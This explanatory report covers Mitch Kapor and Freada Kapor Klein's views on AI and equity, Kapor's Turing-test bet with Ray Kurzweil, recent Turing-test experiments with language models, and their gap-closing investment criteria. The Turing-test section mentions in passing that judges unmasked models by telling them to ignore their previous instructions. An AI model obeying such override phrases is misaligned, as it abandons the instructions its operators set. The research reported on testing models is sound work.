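# Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein on AI, power and equity

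## Who are Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein, and what have they said in public about AI?

Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein are a married American couple, both investors and philanthropists, whose organisations are based in Oakland, California. He founded Lotus Development Corporation, whose spreadsheet program made the IBM personal computer common in offices in the 1980s, and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. She is a social researcher and activist who has worked on sexual harassment and workplace bias since the mid-1970s. Together they built the investment firm Kapor Capital, along with the Kapor Center and the Kapor Foundation, which do research, advocacy and grant-making on who gets to take part in the technology economy. Neither made a career in AI research. Their own statements on AI are few and mostly his. Some concern what computers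 will be able to do, and others concern who will hold the money and power that AI brings.

### Mitch Kapor

Kapor skipped a grade, left high school at 16 and graduated from Yale in 1971. In the Computer History Museum's *Interview with Freada Kapor Klein and Mitch Kapor* (2022), he describes his younger self as a social outsider and a nerd when there was nothing cool about being one. He worked at the software company VisiCorp, where, according to the Charles River Museum's *Mitch Kapor*, he developed the add-in packages VisiPlot and VisiTrend, and then started Lotus.

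The company's spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, came out in 1983. Businesses bought the IBM PC to run it, which is why the Computer History Museum's *Mitch Kapor* calls the program the machine's "killer app".

Kapor included an unusual passage in the business plan he used to raise money for Lotus, which he quotes in his master's thesis, *Principles and Practices of Gap-Closing Investing* (2025). He wrote that he was "unwilling to operate a priori in an overaggressive, profit-only centered style", and that he thought it better to treat people well as an end in itself than as a way to raise productivity. He was willing to lose the funding over this. Ben Rosen, of the investment firm Sevin Rosen, funded the company anyway, though Kapor is not sure how much Rosen noticed the passage.

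Mitch Kapor left Lotus in the late 1980s and began investing in startups. In 1990 he co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and later he was the founding chair of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

### Freada Kapor Klein

Kapor Klein chose her colleges for the strength of their political movements. At the University of California, Berkeley, she did fieldwork with one of the first rape crisis centres in the United States, and she continued that work at the centre in Washington, DC. Women began to call the Washington centre because a boss had told them to sleep with him or lose their jobs. She surveyed the 200 or so rape crisis centres then open in the country and found that every one had received at least one such call within the past year.

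In 1976 she and two colleagues started the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Her official biography, Kapor Center's *Freada Kapor Klein, Ph.D.*, describes it as the first organisation in the US to address sexual harassment. She later earned a doctorate in social policy at Brandeis University. Her dissertation on harassment drew on 20,000 research subjects, half men and half women.

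Lotus recruited her in 1984, as she was finishing her doctorate. Her job was to make the company the most progressive employer in the United States, and she approached it as a researcher would, by creating ways for bad news to reach senior managers. For one of these, the Lotus Grapevine, she put purple boxes in every building and had engineers write a computer system that removed the sender's identifying details. Employees could write anonymously or in confidence. Each message went to the highest-ranking person responsible for its subject, and Kapor told the executives under him that he would hear about anyone who had not answered within five business days. Employees also rated how well their manager and vice-president lived by the company's stated values, and Lotus tied part of the manager's bonus to the ratings.

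It is hard to establish whether all this changed who got hired and promoted. Lotus grew from fewer than 300 employees when she arrived to 2,700 when she left a couple of years later. She told the Computer History Museum that, with so many new people, she could not attribute a rise in the number of women in a given job, or of black programmers, to any particular measure. She was confident only that the company's reputation had attracted talent. She says corporate diversity in tech "gets a failing grade" after decades of effort and billions of dollars.

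After Lotus, Kapor Klein ran a consulting firm, Klein Associates, which investigated workplace bias for clients such as Digital Equipment Corporation and Goldman Sachs. She took on a client only if it let her do the fact-finding properly, which included choosing focus groups herself at random from the full staff list. If a company asked her to leave out someone it regarded as a troublemaker, she insisted on including that person. She also testified before Congress in support of the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

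In 1999 Kapor Klein founded the Level Playing Field Institute to study why corporate diversity efforts had failed. SMASH, a programme she launched in 2003, grew out of the institute and teaches science, technology, engineering and mathematics to low-income high school students of color. Half of its students have been girls from the beginning. According to a speaker's biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Freada Kapor Klein*, its students complete college degrees in those subjects at more than twice the national average rate. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the teaching, since teenagers who sign up for extra science are more likely than most to take science degrees anyway.

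### The organisations and the 2022 handover

She and Kapor had met again in the mid-1990s and married in 1999. His investing and her work on bias were still separate then. According to Kapor's thesis, they were brought together by IDEAL Scholars, a scholarship programme at Berkeley that Kapor Klein co-founded after California's voters passed Proposition 209, which banned affirmative action in public institutions. The programme gave money, computers and tutoring to students from underrepresented groups, many of them the first in their families to go to college. Kapor got to know the students and saw something of himself in them. In the late 2000s Kapor Klein asked him what would happen if they used capital to help people like these students. He was sceptical at first because, like many technology investors, he believed that social benefit comes at the expense of returns.

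Kapor Capital, a venture capital firm, has worked on this principle since 2011. Venture capital investors buy shares in young, privately held companies, expecting many to fail and a few to grow enough to cover the losses. Kapor Capital concentrates on the seed stage, the first round or so of outside investment, when a company has an idea and perhaps a rough product but hasn't yet shown that it is useful to real users. The couple back companies whose products narrow gaps in access, opportunity or outcome for low-income communities and communities of color, and they also aim for high returns. They call this approach gap-closing investing.

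In 2022 the founders handed Kapor Capital to two new managing partners, Brian Dixon and Ulili Onovakpuri. Both had come up through the couple's own programmes. Onovakpuri was an IDEAL Scholar who later proposed that the firm take on summer associates, and Dixon, a computer scientist by training, became the first in 2011. He leads the firm's investments in financial and educational technology, and she leads those in health care. On the podcast Agents of Impact, in *New leadership at Kapor Capital doubles down on diversity and impact* (2022), Kapor Klein called herself and her husband "old white folks" who wanted to make way for Dixon, Onovakpuri and their team. The firm was then raising a new fund, and the podcast's host gave its target as $125 million.

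Because of the handover, an investment that Kapor Capital has made since 2022 is not necessarily the founders' choice, and the firm's later statements should be read with that in mind. The founders are still connected to the firm, which they called "our venture capital firm, Kapor Capital" in a January 2026 opinion article, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Stop Treating Impact Investing as a Side Hustle* (2026). The Kapor Foundation has its own chief executive, Allison Scott, who also sits on the committee that invests its endowment. Kapor Klein is the foundation's co-chair.

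### The MIT degree

Kapor had earlier been a master's student at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He left around 1980, near the end of the programme, to work in software. Bill Aulet, who runs MIT's centre for entrepreneurship, writes about him on the website Disciplined Entrepreneurship. Aulet had admired Kapor since his own early days at IBM, and had once asked him for startup money and received good advice but no money. When he invited Kapor to give MIT's Doriot Lecture, he joked that there might be a problem because Kapor had never graduated. Kapor replied seriously that he had been only two courses short.

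MIT does not give honorary degrees, and Kapor was not going to return to take two classes, so he wrote a thesis for the equivalent credits, with Aulet as his adviser. He received a Master of Science in Management Studies on 29 May 2025, at the age of 74.

The episode adds little to the record on AI. Aulet does not report what Kapor said in the lecture. The thesis is about investing. Its chapters cover the religious roots of ethical finance, how to judge a founder's talent, and whether investors who seek social benefit must accept lower returns. None of them is about AI. The main connection to AI is that Aulet published a summary of the thesis that he had made with NotebookLM, Google's AI research tool.

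### The public record on AI

Kapor's best-known statement on AI is his 2002 bet with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges converse by text and try to tell a computer from a person. Kapor also published an essay explaining his reasons. His other main statement is an interview for a podcast on AI governance, The Road to Accountable AI's *Mitch Kapor* (2025). There he focused on the conduct of AI companies rather than the abilities of machines, and he does not expect the companies to regulate themselves successfully. He also sits on the steering committee of Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that pledged $500 million over five years, as reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025).

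The couple's joint article of January 2026 is an argument about foundation endowments and barely touches on AI. The phrase "safe AI-approaches to learning" appears once, in a list of what gap-closing companies offer.

The Kapor Foundation has been more active on AI than either founder. The Kapor Center has twice announced AI commitments, in 2023 with Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, and in 2025 for Humanity AI. In an article for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, the foundation urged other funders to take a stand and cited that centre's finding that only 10 percent of foundations reported helping their grantees use AI. Kapor and Kapor Klein presumably agree with these positions in outline, but the wording and emphasis are the foundation's.

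| Date | Speaker | Occasion and form | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Kapor | Bet with Ray Kurzweil; essay | Whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 |
| 28 November 2022 | Kapor Klein | Joint interview, Computer History Museum | One remark, on Google's dismissal of AI ethics researchers |
| 1 November 2023 | Kapor Foundation | Foundation statement, Kapor Center | $200 million for "equitable AI", with Harris and nine foundations |
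| May 2025 | Kapor | Master's thesis, MIT | Gap-closing investing; no chapter on AI |
| 23 October 2025 | Kapor Foundation | Foundation statement, Kapor Center | Joins Humanity AI |
| 4 December 2025 | Kapor | Interview, The Road to Accountable AI | Self-regulation, investing, philanthropy |
| 6 January 2026 | Kapor and Kapor Klein | Opinion article, The Chronicle of Philanthropy | Endowments; AI in passing |
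| Undated | Kapor Foundation | Article, Center for Effective Philanthropy | Why funders should engage with AI |

Kapor Klein's only public remark on AI came in a 2022 interview, when she was asked for milestones in the history of corporate diversity. She named Anita Hill's testimony, the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, the murder of George Floyd, and "Timnit Gebru and the other ethical AI people being fired from Google". Gebru, a computer scientist, had co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said the company had fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned. Kapor Klein's point was that each of these events set off a flurry of activity that died down without much lasting change, which is a judgement about companies rather than AI. The Kapor Center had by then helped to fund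 the research institute that Gebru set up after Google, which shows where the couple's sympathies lay but not what Kapor Klein thinks of the technology.

Kapor Klein's career could lead readers to assume she has a view on algorithmic bias, which is systematically worse treatment of some groups by an automated system. Such systems often learn this bias from past human decisions. For example, if a company trains a program to rank job applicants using records of its past hires, and its managers favoured graduates of a few universities, the program will learn to favour them too. It can also disadvantage a racial group without ever receiving data on race. Emilio Castilla, a professor at MIT Sloan, writes in *AI is reinventing hiring* that hiring algorithms are supposed to be objective but are learning human biases all too well.

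Kapor Klein has spent five decades working on the human half of that process. When the museum's interviewer asked each of them for one word of advice, Kapor chose "empathy", which she had been about to say, so she chose "bias". She said that everybody has biases and not all of them are bad, but that the task is to notice which ones are at work when people hire, promote, review performance or decide whom to invite for drinks after work. She did not apply this to machines. Her biography mentions her involvement in the Kapor Foundation's research and meetings on responsible and ethical AI, but does not describe the positions she takes there.

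## What did Mitch Kapor bet that computers would not do by 2029?

Kapor's proposition in *Bet 1* (2002), on the Long Bets website, is "By 2029 no computer – or 'machine intelligence' – will have passed the Turing Test." Kurzweil took the other side. The stake is $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

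### The rules

When the mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950, he left most details of how to run it open. Kurzweil wrote the rules for the bet in consultation with Kapor. Under these rules, a committee of three is in charge: Kurzweil, Kapor, and a third member they choose together, whose views fall between theirs. Either man can send someone in his place.

The committee picks three judges and three people to compete against one computer. The judges must not know these people, either personally or by reputation. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, so each trial includes 24 hours of chats. A session consists of at least three trials. All the candidates try to seem as human as possible, and they may make up their life histories.

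The computer has to meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people. For example, if the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 4, its median (the middle value) is 3. It would meet the second condition if the people's medians were 4, 2 and 1, because 3 is higher than two of them.

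The ranking guards against credulous judges, since a judge who calls all four candidates human must still put them in order. But a computer that no judge could tell from a person would be ranked by chance, and would meet the ranking condition in only somewhat more than half of all trials. Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify whether the computer has to pass every trial in a session or only one, which could decide the bet.

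Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. The rules provide for a final session in 2029, and any committee member can call for an earlier one by finding the money for it.

### Kapor's reasons and Kurzweil's answers

Kapor began by noting that a judge in the test may ask about anything in human experience, real or imagined, and may draw odd analogies between different parts of it. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show Jeopardy!, because both depend on recalling facts. He thought it far less likely that a machine could weave things together in new ways as people do. He also thought that underrating people makes computers seem smarter.

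Kapor mainly argues that a computer cannot have human experiences, which are the basis of memory and identity, and so could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". People perceive and act on their surroundings with their bodies, and he considers this as important as thought in shaping experience. He also argues that emotion is at least as basic as thinking and limits what a person can think, and that people are conscious and can reflect on themselves. A computer has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness.

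Kurzweil agrees that a body matters but thinks it is easier to imitate than a brain. He expected people to be spending a great deal of time by 2029 in virtual reality that engages all the senses, so he thought a virtual body would be enough. He writes that responding appropriately to emotion is the most complex thing people do and is central to the test, but he expected engineers to reproduce it along with the brain's other abilities. He argues that the test doesn't measure consciousness, because a judge can only assess whether a candidate's reactions are convincing, so a machine with no inner life could still pass.

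Later events have most directly tested what Kapor's essay says about learning. Kurzweil expected a machine to get much of its knowledge by reading. Kapor replied that people learn mainly by living, and that book learning builds on that experience. Most of what they know about physical sensation, perception and emotion is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and nobody could fully put it into words. Someone who can ride a bicycle, for example, usually can't explain how they keep their balance. Kapor thought a machine that had scanned a whole library would still lack this knowledge, and that a judge would expose it as a result.

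In his statement for the bet, Kurzweil does not directly answer the point about tacit knowledge. He proposed that researchers scan the brain, work out how each region processes information and build a self-organising system on the same principles. The system would then need an education, as a child does, but it could read all human literature and millions of websites very quickly. He estimated the computing power required by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. This gives 20 million billion operations a second, which he expected conventional chips to reach before 2020.

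Kapor doubted the premise of this plan, because nobody knew whether a mind was only information processing. He pointed out that people had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard. He also placed Kurzweil in a tradition of over-optimism about AI, a charge he has since made against technologists more widely. His example was expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists. They set off an investment boom in the 1980s, which ended in a bust because they could handle only facts in narrow domains. Kurzweil answered that a self-organising system, unlike an expert system, would not have to be programmed link by link.

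The exchange was friendly. Kapor closed his essay by calling Kurzweil smarter and more capable than any machine was going to be. Kurzweil (2002) replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that he only wished this were true.

### What language models have done since

The machines that have come closest to passing are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They learn to produce text mainly from statistical patterns in huge amounts of writing, and then from feedback. Kurzweil had planned on scanning a brain, but nobody built these models that way. They also lack the bodily experience that Kapor thought a machine would need, so they test his claim about book learning fairly directly.

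Jones and Bergen (2026) ran that trial in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, having circulated their first results in 2025. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

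Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of its games, more often than they picked the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 percent, so the judges could usually recognise a weak imitation. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When they told the models only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 won just 36 percent of its games and LLaMa 38 percent.

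Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, each fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 percent of its games. LLaMa won 56 percent, compared with 65 percent among Prolific participants in the shorter games. The extra time may have helped the judges, but a drop of that size could also be due to chance.

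The conversations count against Kapor's argument. In half of the five-minute games, judges asked about opinions, emotions, humour, experiences and the like, which are roughly the topics he expected to expose a machine. But questions about human experience were among the least effective at doing so. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer them easily because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face. If so, people's writing can contain enough traces of their tacit knowledge for a machine to imitate them.

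Judges did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something any AI should know. Kapor had expected ignorance to be a sign of the machine.

Still, the judges were students and paid participants, not the kind of judges Kapor had in mind. Their most common approach was small talk. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding, and that experts in AI or psychology might be better judges.

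Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave judges more time, with games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Thirty-six people played in Finnish against OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. The model wrote its own instructions to sometimes forget details and to avoid arguments that were too balanced. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would beat chance, since models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Instead, the judges got 17 of the 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and were undecided on three.

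The Finnish games were a less thorough test than their length suggests, because everyone had to answer another player's questions while asking their own, and the median judge asked only five. The sample is also too small to rule out that such judges are right about two-thirds of the time.

The Finnish judges' reasoning gives Kapor a little support. They did worst when they relied on language style. In 23 rounds a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and was right in only two. Judges who relied on memories, feelings and tastes were right slightly more often than they were wrong. Signs of bodily and physical experience made no difference, though judges relied on them in only 14 rounds.

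Better evidence for Kapor comes from an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven ran with Arminen in 2025. As Segersven and Henttonen describe it, the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor predicted this kind of gap, and other climbers know from experience what to ask.

### Has anyone won the bet?

Language models have passed the version of the Turing test that most researchers regard as standard, but not the much harder version in the bet.

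| | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen | The bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Students and paid online participants | Volunteers from a university's participant database | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Human rivals | One per game | One per game | Three per trial |
| Time | 5 or 15 minutes, shared between both witnesses | 30–100 minutes, median of five questions | Two hours with each candidate |
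| Standard for a pass | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance | Two of three judges call the computer human, and it ranks level with or above two of the three people |
| Result | Pass, with a persona prompt | Pass | No result |

A judge in the bet would spend eight hours in conversation, 32 times as long as in Jones and Bergen's longer games. A model would have to keep an invented life consistent for two hours while the judge returns to earlier answers and looks for contradictions. Kapor or his representative would also have a say in choosing the judges, and could press for people who know how language models fail. Current models might still pass, but the published experiments are too short and their judges too inexpert to show whether they would.

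Kapor and Kurzweil both have reason to want a long test. Kapor's argument depends on a judge with the skill and time to probe. Kurzweil maintains that a machine without fully human-level intelligence could not pass a properly designed test, whatever tricks it used. Jones and Bergen think their short test measures how humanlike a system seems rather than how intelligent it is, so passing it does not establish what Kurzweil wanted the bet to show.

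As of December 2026, there is no public record that anyone has settled or conceded the bet, and no known public comment on it by Kapor since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* specifies that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation will count.

Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. After reports in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Christopher Wink's reading notes on Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* list the bet as still running to 2029.

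Forecasters on Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win. The 524 who answered its still-open question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), put the chance of a pass at 85 percent.

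## How do they judge whether a technology narrows or widens inequality?

When Kapor and Kapor Klein consider investing in a technology, they ask who will be better off and who will be worse off if it succeeds. They explain this approach in their 2023 book *Closing the Equity Gap*, and Kapor develops it in his MIT thesis.

Kapor told Mondalek in an interview about the book, *How investing in ‘impact start-ups’ can help level the playing field*, that they also ask the usual investor questions, such as how large the market could become and how strong the team is. But a company qualifies only if closing a gap is part of its core business, so donations and volunteering on the side don't count.

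The Kapor Center's *Dear Investors (Part 2)* cites PreK12 Plaza as a company that closes a gap in access. The company translates school materials into 25 languages so that immigrant parents can help with homework. The couple call a product gap-widening if it mainly gives more advantages to people who already have them. One example is a health app that only the affluent can afford.

So a product can fail the test without making anyone worse off in absolute terms. The couple's reasoning is easiest to accept where people compete for something scarce. If rich children use an expensive app to get into selective colleges, other children lose places. The reasoning is harder to accept in medicine, where one patient's better treatment need not harm another's health and expensive treatments sometimes become cheap.

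The business model often matters more than the technology. Kapor Capital (2019) used the example of a literacy tool, which widens the gap between rich and poor children if a company sells it at a premium to wealthy families. Kapor Capital would count the same tool as gap-closing if the company sold it to a school district for every pupil.

Kapor Capital declines to invest when a technology's effect on inequality is unclear. Kapor Klein said in Axios' *Kapor Capital wants to dispel myths about do-good investing* (2019) that the firm had turned down many companies whose technology was perfectly fine because it couldn't tell who would win or lose. This rule is easier to apply to a tutoring app than to a general-purpose language model, which both a struggling pupil and a hedge fund might use.

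### Measuring the effect

Kapor argues in his thesis that each sector needs its own measure. For educational software, he would count how many students it serves in Title I schools, which receive federal money because many of their pupils are poor. For financial technology, he would count how many people with low credit scores it helps. He opposes combining these measures into a single score because a company could then offset its failure to pay a living wage by keeping textiles out of landfill.

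Before investing, the firm asks who will benefit, whether it can measure the benefit, and whether the benefit will grow with the company. Afterwards, the company reports social results alongside financial ones. These often include its users' income, race and location, and changes in their wages, education or health.

Kapor sets a stricter standard for a tool that helps first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, stay enrolled. He would count it as having an impact only if it demonstrably narrowed the gap between these students and others. Better results for first-generation students wouldn't be enough, because the other students might improve more.

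The firm's published totals fall short of that standard. Kapor Capital (2024) reported that its companies had served more than 320 million students and 13.8 million patients since 2011. The totals cover about 54 percent of its companies and don't show how many of the students were poor, or whether poor students gained on richer ones. Kapor sees room for improvement and suggests that the firm adopt a method from Reach Capital, an education investor that has developed a numerical measure of impact and often uses outside evaluations of its companies' products.

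### Products before founders

People often refer founders of color to Kapor Capital because they assume it will want to fund them. Kapor calls this a misunderstanding and illustrates it with a story his colleagues often repeat. Two Black founders had developed a robot bartender that corner shops in low-income neighbourhoods could use to sell mixed drinks. Ben Jealous, then a partner at the firm and formerly president of the civil rights organisation NAACP, said that the last thing Black communities needed was a product that made alcohol more available and more attractive. The firm turned it down as gap-widening. Kapor writes that the firm would have been more receptive to founders of any background who offered those shops affordable fresh produce.

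Women who make luxury health and beauty products get the same answer, and they are often offended because investors badly underfund women. But Kapor Capital backed a white man whose company made a wearable monitor to reduce premature births, which disproportionately affect low-income women of color. When he tried to raise more money, a women's health fund rejected him because of his gender.

Kapor writes that the firm's criteria do not include a founder's group identity, and that its diverse portfolio is a by-product of looking for gap-closing companies. In the fund it launched in 2021, 82 percent of companies have at least one founder from an underrepresented background, a category that includes all women and immigrants.

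The firm describes its practice slightly differently in its 2024 report, which lists three considerations: the product's effect, the founders' motivation (including whether they have experienced the problem themselves), and the diversity of the team and its hiring plans. The firm also concluded that it was investing too little in Latino-led companies and planned to use this finding to decide where to look for new ones. Since 2016 it has required the companies it funds to set diversity goals, though not quotas, and it has refused further funding to more than one company that made little effort. Identity therefore influences where the firm looks and what it expects of a company, but it does not make up for a product that fails the test.

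### The myth of meritocracy

Kapor Klein begins her account of bias in hiring and funding with what she calls the myth of meritocracy, the belief that success in technology and venture capital comes purely from talent and hard work. People start with unequal schooling, money and contacts, and those who judge them have biases. Investors treat a Stanford degree or a job at a famous company as proof of talent, although it partly reflects a privileged start. When the people they choose succeed, investors take this as confirmation that they can spot the best. Kapor calls the result a "mirrortocracy" because investors pick people who resemble themselves.

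Warm introductions, in which someone the investor trusts recommends a founder, help keep this going. They save time for firms that receive thousands of pitches a year, and a recommendation carries some information. But founders can only get one if they know the right people. Kapor Capital instead takes pitches through its website and asks every applicant the same questions.

Kapor Klein would judge people by distance traveled, meaning how far they have come given their starting point and the barriers they met. The thesis and the book both cite Ruben Harris, who co-founded Career Karma to help people from unusual backgrounds train for technology jobs. Harris came from Atlanta and knew nobody in the industry except people he had met on Twitter. Kapor argues that a founder's persistence is a better bet than a startup's plan, because the plan will probably change and the founder's character is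 less likely to.

The couple's diagnosis has more support than their remedy, which is to judge founders by distance traveled. Black founders received less than 0.5 percent of US venture capital in 2023, according to the firm's 2024 report, while Black workers made up 13 percent of the labour force. The couple blame both investors' bias and earlier disadvantages for that gap, but the figures don't show how much each contributes. The firm claimed in 2019 that distance traveled predicts long-term success far better than the schools a founder attended, but it published no comparison to support this. Harris's story isn't enough evidence either, because it leaves out founders who overcame as much and failed.

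Kapor's main example of a remedy in hiring is Interviewing.io, a company in the firm's portfolio that runs anonymous technical interviews. It hides candidates' names and résumés and disguises their voices, so interviewers can judge only their performance. This should reduce bias based on race, gender, age or education, but it can't correct for unequal preparation, and it also hides distance traveled. Suppose two programmers do equally well, one after years of private tuition and the other after learning on a borrowed laptop. An anonymous interviewer would rate them the same, while Kapor Klein would see more promise in the second.

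### Where AI comes in

Kapor mentions AI only twice in his 77-page thesis. He first gives "the ongoing AI revolution" as an example of the disruptive changes that good investing practice must adapt to. Two pages later, in a passage on hiring, he writes that résumé filters and algorithmic tools often replicate human biases and so make diverse talent less visible. He cites no study and names no tool, but the remark fits Kapor Klein's account of how employers mistake pedigree for talent.

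He also discusses Numerade, a tutoring company, without mentioning AI. Its teacher-made videos cover more than 6,000 science and mathematics textbooks, and he praises them as an alternative to private tutors who charge $50 to $300 an hour.

The firm connected its test to AI more directly in its 2024 report, where it wrote that educational technology can narrow or widen gaps between rich and poor, and that it thinks of AI in the same way. Its examples included Numerade, which by then had an AI tutor called Ace and cost less than ten dollars a month, and Lirvana Labs, whose app uses AI to personalise lessons for young children. A low price makes it easier for poor families to use such a product, but the firm offered no evidence in the report that their children caught up with richer ones.

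In a January 2026 article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Kapor and Kapor Klein briefly mention safe AI approaches to learning in a list of gap-closing investments. They write that every kind of investment on the list brought both top returns and good social outcomes, but they name no AI company and do not explain what would make an approach safe.

### An AI tutor as a test case

A trial in Sierra Leone shows how much an investor's judgment of an AI product can depend on which gap they measure. Neither Kapor nor Kapor Klein is known to have commented publicly on the trial, so this application of their test is this report's own.

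*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, describes the trial. It involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Gemini as a tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Pairs of students shared a device, and their teachers planned and led the lessons. The other classes continued as usual.

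On average, the tutor raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most from the tutor. The gain rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial skill. If the average student gained 0.26, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. The tutor therefore widened the gap between these two students by about 0.39 standard deviations.

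The tutor does well on the simpler of Kapor's measures for education, which counts the low-income students a product serves. The schools are in Sierra Leone, a poor country with few qualified teachers, where fewer than two-thirds of students finish junior secondary school. Kapor Capital's *Impact* defines impact only for communities in the United States, so the firm would have to extend its definition to include the tutor. The tutor may also narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries, but only if students in richer countries gain less from similar tools, which a trial in one district cannot show.

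By Mitch Kapor's stricter measure, the tutor fails if the gap that matters is between strong and weak students. If the gap that matters is between rich and poor families, the result depends on whether the stronger students came from richer families.

The trial also exposes a weakness in the couple's literacy example. They assume that a tool becomes gap-closing once a school district provides it to every pupil. In Sierra Leone, the tutor was free for families and everyone in the chosen classes could use it, but the gap in mathematics still grew. The researchers write that new educational technology frequently widens gaps. They want it to narrow them, and suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills hold weaker students back. Ghahramani (2026) of Google DeepMind likewise acknowledged in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the tools need to give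 the most help to the students who need it most. To apply the couple's test properly, an investor would have to check who learns more, as well as who can afford the product.

### Does closing gaps cost investors money?

The couple say their approach need not produce a concessionary return, meaning a lower financial return accepted in exchange for social benefit. Their main evidence is Kapor Capital's 2019 report, which covers 102 companies the firm first backed between 2011 and 2017. Axios reported that the firm had invested about $60 million in them. The firm compared its results as of 30 September 2018 with the thresholds for the top quarter of venture funds under $100 million, using PitchBook and Cambridge Associates data.

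| Measure | Kapor Capital | Top-quarter threshold, PitchBook | Top-quarter threshold, Cambridge Associates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rate of return, per year | 29.02% | 25.96% | 26.50% |
| Total value as a multiple of money invested | 3.0 | 2.39 | 1.86 |

The internal rate of return accounts for when money went in and came out. A multiple of 3.0 means that the cash investors have received, plus the estimated value of what they still hold, comes to three dollars for every dollar invested. The firm left out its earlier investments in Uber and the communications company Twilio, which would have raised its returns dramatically.

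Kapor Capital calculated the results itself, and most of its holdings were still shares it could not easily sell. It generally valued a company at the price investors had paid in that company's latest funding round. Other venture funds rely on similar estimates, but the firm's lead in annual return was only about three percentage points, and later write-downs could have erased it. The firm did not separately report how much cash it had received. Kapor's thesis, written almost seven years after the measurement date, repeats the 2018 figures. He attributes them to a "first fund" launched in 2011, although elsewhere he dates the firm's three funds to 2015, 2018 and 2021.

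The couple's confidence has varied with the occasion. In 2019 the firm wrote that its results had so far proved its hypothesis. In 2023 Kapor told Mondalek that the conventional view of impact investing did not stand up to logic and reason. In his 2025 thesis, he called the evidence "suggestive, not conclusive", because so many things affect whether a venture investment succeeds. In the January 2026 article, he and Kapor Klein wrote of the "myth of concessionary returns". The thesis's assessment is right, because one successful portfolio shows that investors don't always have to give up returns, but not how often they do.

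In the 2026 article, the couple use this claim to argue for changing how American foundations invest. Foundations give away about 5 percent of their assets each year and keep the other 95 percent in endowments. The couple say a foundation can undo its own work if it invests its endowment in businesses that worsen the problems its grants address. They want foundations to choose investments that serve their missions and to tie investment chiefs' pay partly to social results. Foundations hold more than $1.6 trillion, about as much as the world's impact investments, so the couple calculate that foundations could double the total.

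For wider evidence, they cite a review by New York University's Stern business school and Rockefeller Asset Management of more than 1,000 research papers. The review found that values-based investing improved financial performance on average over the long term. But those papers mostly concern environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, which investors often use to manage risks at large companies. Kapor explains in his thesis why gap-closing investing differs from ESG, so the review provides little evidence on whether startups that serve poor people make good investments.

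Critics think the hardest social problems usually need subsidy. Bildner (2023), who runs the Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation, argued in *Impact Investing Can’t Deliver by Chasing Market Returns* that the harder investors push for impact in disadvantaged communities, the further they move from market returns. His foundation has made more than 220 investments over 20 years, most of them grants and about a quarter in for-profit companies. He considers just getting the money back from those companies a huge win.

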